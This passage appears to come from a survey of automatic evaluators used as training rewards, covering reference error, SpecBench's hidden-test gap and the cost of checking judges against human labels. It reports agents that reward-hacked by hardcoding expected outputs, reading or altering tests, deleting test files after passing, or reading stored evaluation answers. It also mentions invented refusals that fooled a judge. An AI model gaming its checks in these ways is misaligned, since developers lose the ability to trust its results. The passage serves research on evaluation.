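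Wang's smaller policy made no detectable gain with either reward, so the judge was not the only obstacle there. The result of Wen and colleagues' control, which rewarded true correctness, agrees with the table. Kenton and colleagues did find one advantage for the AI judge: the policy's reward on new problems stayed closer to its reward on the training problems.

These checks also have reference error, because the rule they apply is narrower than what the user wants. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Unit tests cover only the inputs someone chose. A proof checker can confirm a valid proof of a formal statement that doesn't match the claim the user had in mind.

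*SpecBench* (2026) measures this gap for programming. It gives an AI agent a description of a system and a set of visible tests, each of which checks a single feature. Hidden tests then combine these features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking, though some of it may be ordinary failure to make a large program work.

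Other cases are less ambiguous. *EvilGenie* (2025) counts an agent as reward hacking if it writes the expected results into its program, reads them from the test file or alters the tests. The paper also describes agents that deleted the test files after passing. In early experiments for *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents with file system access could find stored results from previous evaluations and read the answers there.

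An agent that can write files may be able to edit its tests, whereas atoms in a simulation cannot edit the DFT program. The developer therefore has to keep the tests out of the agent's reach. More labels would not solve this security problem.

A solution can pass even a secure test for the wrong reason. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls a pass "unearned" if the solution does not reflect the ability that the task should measure. To find such passes, a judge examined 3,810 successful attempts. A pass counted as legitimate unless the judge found evidence against it, so passes that relied on a trick the judge missed would still count towards the score. The test gives repeatable results, but judgement is still needed to decide whether a pass is meaningful.

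Many goals have no such test. Kenton and colleagues cite summarising long documents, open-ended research and weighing competing values as examples. A program can check that a summary is under 200 words and that its quotations appear in the source, but not whether it left out the point that mattered most to the reader. A developer who rewards only what a program can check will get short summaries with accurate quotations, but nothing will correct their choice of content.

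### Checking the substitute against people

An automatic evaluator is faster and more consistent than people, but a developer needs human labels to measure how far its answers are from what people want. Those labels must cover the kind of outputs the evaluator will judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose developers had adjusted its instructions on a small set of software projects. The judge matched human labels 80% of the time on those projects, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

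A precise measurement takes many labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimated how often a recent DeepSeek model agreed with the users of Chatbot Arena. The method used verdicts from three cheaper AI judges to save human labels, but it still needed about 1,970 of them to narrow the estimate to a range of seven percentage points. No other method in the comparison reached that precision with the labels available.

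At $1 each, these labels would cost about $2,000, much less than labelling a whole training run by hand. But training changes the policy's outputs, so the developer has to measure again. Anthropic collected 4,400 human labels a week for training, and repeating the measurement in each weekly round would have taken almost half that many.

Large errors take far fewer human comparisons to find. If people preferred the invented refusals to a real story in one case out of ten, 20 comparisons would almost certainly have shown that the 90% win rate was false. Errors are harder to find when wrong answers persuade both people and the judge, because the human labels then contain the same errors as the automatic ones and the measured gap is small.
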